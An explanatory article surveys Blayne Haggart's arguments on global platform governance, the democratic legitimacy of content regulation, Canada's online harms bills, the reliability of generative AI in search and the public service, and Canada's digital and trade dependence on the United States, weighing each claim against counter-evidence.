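If governments are going to regulate the internet, somebody has to decide whose rules apply to a company that operates almost everywhere. Haggart (2019), in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, took up this problem in a conference paper, and a journal published the article in 2020. He adapted an argument about the world economy by the economist Dani Rodrik. Haggart's three goals are democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance, by which he means one set of rules for everyone. He argued that the world can combine any two of them but cannot fully have all three:

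1. With global rules and nation-states, governments must adapt to rules that their voters did not choose.
2. With global rules and democracy, the world would need a single political community that could hold the rule-makers to account, and none exists.
3. With democracy and nation-states, each electorate makes its own rules, and the rules will differ.

The conflict comes from disagreement about speech. Some democracies ban Holocaust denial, for instance, while American law protects it, so a single global rule would overrule one electorate or the other. Haggart therefore thinks it is more useful to ask who should set the limits on speech than what those limits should be.

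He tested four proposals this way. Facebook planned an Oversight Board of 40 people to hear appeals about posts, but the company would help choose the members and would still write the rules. David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on free expression, wanted platforms to follow international human rights law. Haggart objected that the platforms would then decide what that law meant. Britain's *Online Harms White Paper* proposed a national regulator responsible to Parliament, which satisfied democracy and sovereignty but offered little guidance on cooperation between countries.

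He preferred a 2018 speech in which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, distinguished democratic governments from others and called for democracies to cooperate. Haggart compared this to the economic order after the Second World War, when countries traded under common rules but kept room to manage their own economies. Democracies would make their own laws on content and agree on a minimal set of shared rules to make their systems "interoperable", or able to work together. He also raised the possibility of breaking up Facebook by country, which would create a Canadian company subject to Canadian law.

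"Theorem" is too strong a word, because Haggart offers no formal proof and rules out only achieving all three goals "simultaneously and in full". His own solution gives up uniform rules but keeps a good deal of cross-border communication, so the conflict is a trade-off. He also doesn't settle who would decide which governments are democratic enough to join, a gap like the one he found in Kaye's plan, which didn't settle who would decide which governments had bad intentions.

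A different objection, in *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, follows from the work of Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist. Drezner had argued earlier that global governance works when the great powers agree, and he defined great powers as jurisdictions with large markets. Haggart's framework can identify the most legitimate arrangement, but on Drezner's account, a country of Canada's size would have little say in whether anyone adopted it.

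### Democratic legitimacy

Haggart and Clara Iglesias Keller, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, wrote *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (2021). The paper replaces the single test of who decides with three tests of legitimacy taken from studies of the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people under the rules have a say in making them, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results work and fit people's values.

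They found that proposals which bypass the state rely too heavily on good process. People rarely give an institution much credit for a good process, although a bad one can discredit it. Facebook held workshops on its Oversight Board for 650 people and received 1,206 responses to a questionnaire, when it had about 2.5 billion users. The board could explain and publish its decisions, but users had no say over the rules it applied.

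Courts have a stronger claim to legitimacy in a democracy, but they decide one case at a time. In Brazil a television personality sued YouTube over an unauthorized video. Copies kept reappearing, and the judge ordered internet providers to block the whole site, which cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

The British plan did best on input legitimacy, because elected politicians would create the regulator and could change it. Haggart and Iglesias Keller acknowledge that letting a regulator define legal content as harmful could weaken that claim. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, argues more generally that the qualities that supposedly make a digital regulator effective, such as technical expertise and close relations with industry, also distance it further from the democratic public. Britain's Parliament passed a version of the plan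 in 2023, after ministers dropped the duties concerning content that was legal but harmful to adults.

### Bill C-63

Canada's government introduced its own online harms bill, C-63, in February 2024. The bill would have required large social media services to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content and to remove, within 24 hours, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A new commission would have enforced it. The design resembled the British one. It did well on Haggart's question of who decides, because an elected Parliament would have set the terms.

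The bill's democratic origin was not enough to impress him, and he titled his May 2024 assessment for CIGI "Good Politics, (Mostly) Empty Policy". The government defended the bill as a way to protect children and make platforms responsible for risks they had created. Civil liberties groups, unlike Haggart, criticized it for going too far, especially in its heavier penalties for hate crimes. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

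## What does he argue about AI and Canada's dependence on the United States?

Haggart argues that people should not accept text from generative AI as knowledge, and that Canada is unwise to run its government and economy on technology that American companies control. He made the first argument soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The second became more prominent after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and talked of annexing Canada.

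### ChatGPT and Google's AI search

In *Blayne Haggart discusses concerns about new ChatGPT chatbot* (2023), he defended the universities that had banned ChatGPT and the publishers that refused to list it as an author. His reasoning was about where a text gets its authority:

1. Readers trust journalists and scholars because of how they work. They gather evidence, cite sources and use methods that others can check.
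2. ChatGPT produces the words most likely to follow one another, like a long version of the autocomplete in an email program.
3. Its sentences may be true, but nobody can trace them back to evidence, so they don't deserve the trust that similar sentences from a reporter would get.

Haggart wrote that academics who used it ran an "existential risk", meaning a risk to scientific knowledge. He has no known writing on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

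He described a related CIGI essay to fellow internet researchers in *Article of possible interest*, a mailing list post. He argued there that the reaction to the chatbot showed dataism gaining ground on scientific thinking and changing whom people regard as experts.

In May 2024 Google began answering some searches with AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model. Some of them told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. In *Blayne Haggart discusses pitfalls of using AI to power Google search* (2024), Haggart argued that the model was working normally when it produced these answers, because it always assembles statistically likely text. He was more worried that Google handled 90% of Canadian searches. Google relied on advertising revenue, so it had reason to keep users on its own pages instead of sending them to the news sites that had done the reporting.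 It also ranked pages by how many others linked to them, which he called a popularity contest. That description is a little unfair, because a link, like a citation, reflects someone's decision that a page was worth pointing to.

He wanted governments to set minimum standards for search results and ban the use of search data for personalized advertising. He also wanted search companies to be under national democratic oversight but interoperable across borders, the arrangement he had favoured for social media in 2019.

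Haggart wrote in 2024 that language models cannot reason, and in late 2025 he and Tusikov still held that nobody could ever trust the output of generative AI. These claims are too sweeping. Current models work through problems in steps, and they write software and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A checked proof is correct however it was produced. Chatbots also search the web and link to what they find, so readers can often check the sources, which Haggart had said was impossible. His argument is stronger when nobody checks the output, because a fluent answer looks the same whether or not it is true.

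### AI in the public service

Checking may not happen in government. Mark Carney, prime minister since March 2025, wants to use AI widely in the public service while cutting jobs. Haggart and Tusikov have criticized the plan twice in the online magazine Policy Options. Their first article, *What the Canadian government is missing on AI*, mentioned the job cuts as part of a broader criticism of federal policy. Policy Options lists it under 13 November 2025, and Haggart's faculty page at Brock University mistakenly gives the year as 2026.

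The fuller argument came on 30 April 2026 in *The Carney government's embrace of AI will put lives at risk*, also in Policy Options. By then the government planned to cut 28,000 jobs by 2029. Haggart and Tusikov argued as follows:

1. Generative AI sometimes presents false information as true, and nobody can fully fix this because the software works by probability. Algorithms that sort people or cases inherit the errors and biases of their data and designers.
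2. Keeping a "human in the loop" to approve the results is not enough. People tend to defer to computers, and overworked staff have less time to check them.
3. Staff who rely on the software also lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes.
4. Safe use therefore requires skilled people to review the work at every step, so the government should not expect to save on labour.

They supported this with cases. Canada's immigration department acknowledged using generative AI on a permanent residence application that it refused. The software had made up the applicant's current job duties, which then did not match the experience she claimed. In Quebec, a 2025 overhaul of social assistance used algorithms to help determine eligibility and eliminated caseworkers who followed a file from start to finish. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible. Three people died of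 listeria in 2024 after the Canadian Food Inspection Agency relied on an algorithm and bad data to decide which plants to inspect. Australia's "robodebt" program, which began in 2016, wrongly identified 450,000 people as involved in welfare fraud.

The cases are good evidence that automation can do serious harm when a government cuts staff at the same time. They are weaker evidence about generative AI, which was involved only in the immigration case. Robodebt spread people's annual income evenly over the year, a calculation that needs no AI, and in Quebec a person gave the wrong answer. The immigration department says that its AI tools neither reject applications nor recommend rejection. Haggart and Tusikov reply that a false summary can still mislead the official who decides, and the refused application supports their point.

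In a 2026 opinion piece in The Tyee, Haggart and Tusikov cite another failure, a federal tax chatbot that the auditor general found was wrong 66% of the time. But the same audit found that human agents at the tax agency's call centres also got most questions about personal taxes wrong. A fair test of AI in government would compare it with the existing service, and Haggart and Tusikov don't make that comparison.

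Their conclusion about savings also needs more support. Checking a document can take much less time than writing it, so a department could review everything and still need fewer people. But they have good reason to distrust the official forecasts, since the Phoenix payroll system was supposed to save $70 million a year and has instead cost the federal government $4.34 billion to repair.

The claim about lost skills is the hardest to test. Haggart and Tusikov wrote that the more you use these technologies, "the worse your overall skills will become", but they gave no measurements. In a Bluesky post that May, Haggart (2026) went further and predicted that once today's senior experts are gone, generative AI "will crater education, the economy and society". It is too early to see such an effect across the economy, since only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the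 year to mid-2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Haggart also assumes that the software will always need experts to correct it, and the damage would depend on how often it did.

### Microsoft and digital sovereignty

In the November 2025 article in Policy Options, Haggart and Tusikov argued that Canada was losing its digital sovereignty, the ability to use its own laws to control the digital systems and data it depends on. They wrote that the United States was becoming an authoritarian country that threatened Canada's economy and autonomy, and that American technology companies were beholden to the US government. Canada relied on those companies for cloud storage, online commerce and much of the hardware and software behind AI. Whether the companies obeyed Canadian law could therefore depend on what the US government wanted.

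They thought Ottawa had misread the situation as a trade dispute that would end in normal relations. Their main example was Cohere, a Toronto AI company that Ottawa was backing with $240 million and wanted to use in the public service. Cohere had partnered with CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, to run a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. They asked how this made Canada's data more independent.

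A few weeks later Microsoft (2025) announced $19 billion of investment in Canada between 2023 and 2027, including more than $7.5 billion over the next two years. It also published a five-point plan to protect Canada's digital sovereignty. The company promised to:

- open a centre in Ottawa to track hackers together with the Canadian authorities;
- keep more data in Canada, including what users type into its Copilot assistant;
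- let customers hold their own encryption keys, and challenge government demands for Canadian customers' data wherever it had legal grounds;
- offer Cohere's models on its cloud;
- fight any order to suspend its services to Canadian governments, in court if necessary.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told The Logic that this was "the most robust digital sovereignty plan that we have announced anywhere".

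Haggart (2026) replied in The Conversation that Microsoft was promising something it could not deliver. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the American government without France's approval. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he answered, but added that it had never happened. Microsoft can challenge a demand, but an American court would decide the case and might rule against the company.

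Haggart considered the law only half of the problem, because Washington can also informally pressure American technology companies, which need it to negotiate favourable trade terms and buy their products. He pointed to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, which those companies had abetted, and to Tusikov's research on governments that push companies to do more than the law requires. A hostile administration might take Canadians' data or cut off the email and office software that Canadian institutions use every day.

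In Brock University's *Microsoft’s investment in Canadian AI infrastructure puts data at risk* (2025), he said that what matters is which company runs the servers, not where they are. BetaKit's *Microsoft to spend $7.5 billion on AI data centre expansion* likewise reports experts' view that storing data in Canada does not guarantee sovereignty over it. His November article cites a KPMG survey in which 94% of public servants wanted Canadian data used in language models to be stored in Canada. The survey is weaker support for his argument because, by his own account, domestic storage would not solve the problem.

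He is right that a contract with Microsoft cannot override American law, but he overstates the CLOUD Act when he writes that it requires American law to take precedence over other countries' laws. American authorities still need a warrant or another legal order, and companies can contest one that conflicts with foreign law. He also doesn't address Microsoft's best answer, encryption. If a customer alone holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. Encryption doesn't prevent service from being cut off, however, and Microsoft offers only to resist a cut-off for as long as the courts allow.

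The Canadian government argues that sovereignty leaves room for foreign partners. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, welcomed Microsoft's investment and has said that "sovereignty does not mean solitude". He is open to including American companies such as OpenAI in the "Canadian sovereign cloud" that Carney has promised. Haggart accepts that no country is self-sufficient and that all gain from foreign expertise, but he objects to relying on the United States under a president who has declared himself above international law.

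Haggart proposes that Canada develop its own expertise and systems and work with others, particularly in Europe, on replacements for Microsoft's and Google's services. France and Germany are already working on an alternative to Google Docs. He called the task "a huge challenge" but not impossible. In an interview with Maisha Hasan, a local reporter, he suggested a more limited start by asking which parts of the country's data infrastructure are essential enough to protect.

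### The federal strategy and Bill C-34

The government published its AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, after more than 11,000 submissions from the public. The strategy mainly aims to get Canadians to use AI, with a target of raising business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. It forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a 3% increase in GDP. It also promises free AI training, new privacy and online safety laws, and a leading supercomputer by 2031.

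The strategy is closer to Haggart's view of dependence than his criticism of Ottawa would suggest. It describes Canada as "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and acknowledges that Canadian organizations rely on foreign providers for computing. It also reports 20 new economic and defence partnerships in a year, 11 of which cover AI. These partnerships make it harder to argue that the government is simply waiting for relations with Washington to recover.

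Haggart's position differs from the strategy's on what government should do first. The strategy aims to widen the use of AI by building public trust, while Haggart and Tusikov wrote in 2025 that Ottawa was so eager to spread AI that it was "neglecting its central role as a regulator". Haggart is not known to have responded to the strategy itself, but the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes a similar complaint about it in Policy Options (2026). The strategy's "Trusted AI" certificate is voluntary, and its AI Safety Institute can test a model and publish the results but cannot stop anyone from deploying it.

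In 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which revives much of Bill C-63, adds a ban on social media for children under 16, and extends the rules to chatbots. A new regulator would judge whether companies had met a "duty to act responsibly". In Policy Options (2026), Haggart and Tusikov objected that this relies on companies to police themselves and involves the government only afterwards. They thought the duty might suit a daycare, which has no interest in harming children. But Haggart compares social media companies to tobacco companies, because they make money from what harms the public.

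They would regulate the business model directly. A regulator could limit the data a platform collects, or push it towards subscriptions and advertising based only on what a user is currently searching for or reading. It could also require that recommendation algorithms slow the spread of hateful material.

Haggart and Tusikov describe the duty as a largely voluntary form of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with their reference to "significant fines". They also rely on the Australian scholar John Braithwaite, who thinks regulators should start with persuasion and move to punishment when it fails. A duty backed by fines could work that way. Haggart and Tusikov would answer that these companies have had twenty years of persuasion and that the US president now encourages them to resist.

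### Trade, CUSMA and Mark Carney

Haggart expresses the same doubt about American promises in his recent writing on trade. In *Copyfight* he had argued that NAFTA's guarantee of market access helped Canada resist American demands. By September 2024, before Trump's re-election, he was writing that free trade could no longer protect Canada from American power. In February 2025, as Trump threatened tariffs despite CUSMA, he wrote in the Globe and Mail that the deal offered neither free trade nor a real agreement. That month he also wrote that the trade war was forcing Canada to revive a decades-old plan to depend less on the United States, though in 2001 he had doubted that diversification could make much difference.

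CUSMA required its three governments to review it in July 2026. That May, Haggart warned against treating the talks as only about tariffs. Modern trade agreements also limit what governments may regulate, and he thought Washington wanted to limit Canada's power to regulate the digital economy. CUSMA already prevents Canada from generally requiring companies to keep their computing facilities in the country as a condition of doing business there. In 2025, Ottawa also gave up its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American companies, to keep trade talks going. Haggart complained that Carney had gained only the chance to keep negotiating.

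He thinks Canada needs a much broader rethink. On 25 March 2025, during the federal election campaign, he joined the political scientists Jörg Broschek and Érick Duchesne and the economist Patrick Leblond in an open letter to the next prime minister. They asked for a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, on Canada's future. An earlier royal commission, led by Donald Macdonald, recommended free trade with the United States in 1985. It took almost three years, which is slow if the danger is as immediate as Haggart believes. But a long inquiry is consistent with his and Tusikov's complaint that the 30-day consultation on AI in October 2025 was far too short.

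Carney won that election on a promise to defend Canadian sovereignty, and Haggart has been a harsh critic since. In July 2025 he asked in the Globe and Mail whether anyone had told Carney that the United States was no longer a friend. Later that month he and Duchesne dismissed Carney's "nation-building" program as a throwback. In posts from May 2026 he agreed with a columnist that Carney talks like a Nordic social democrat and governs like Margaret Thatcher. He also opposed privatizing a federal centre that makes photonic chips, which he considered a key public research asset at a time of growing economic nationalism.

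People who favour continued integration think Haggart underrates its benefits. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Reshaping Canada's Economy. Policy Must Catch Up* warns that investment could leave if Canada's rules are much stricter than those of its trading partners. It recommends that Ottawa put adoption and commercialization first. Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) credits the company's customers and partners with adding $60 billion to Canada's GDP and supporting 426,000 jobs. Those figures come from an interested party, but replacing services on that scale would clearly be expensive. Full independence is also out of reach for now, since almost all advanced AI chips are made abroad. Jaxson Khan's August 2026 Policy Options article, "Canada shouldn't try to build everything it needs for the AI era", argues against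 attempting it.

Haggart doesn't propose that Canada build everything itself, and he wants European partners. He and the integrationists disagree mostly about whether the damage Washington could do by using Canada's dependence against it justifies the certain cost of leaving American technology. His articles on AI don't estimate how likely that damage is or what the alternatives would cost. He could do so in *Canada: Navigating the age of uncertainty*, a book on economic policy in the age of Trump, digital upheaval and the climate emergency, which Lorimer expects to publish in 2027.
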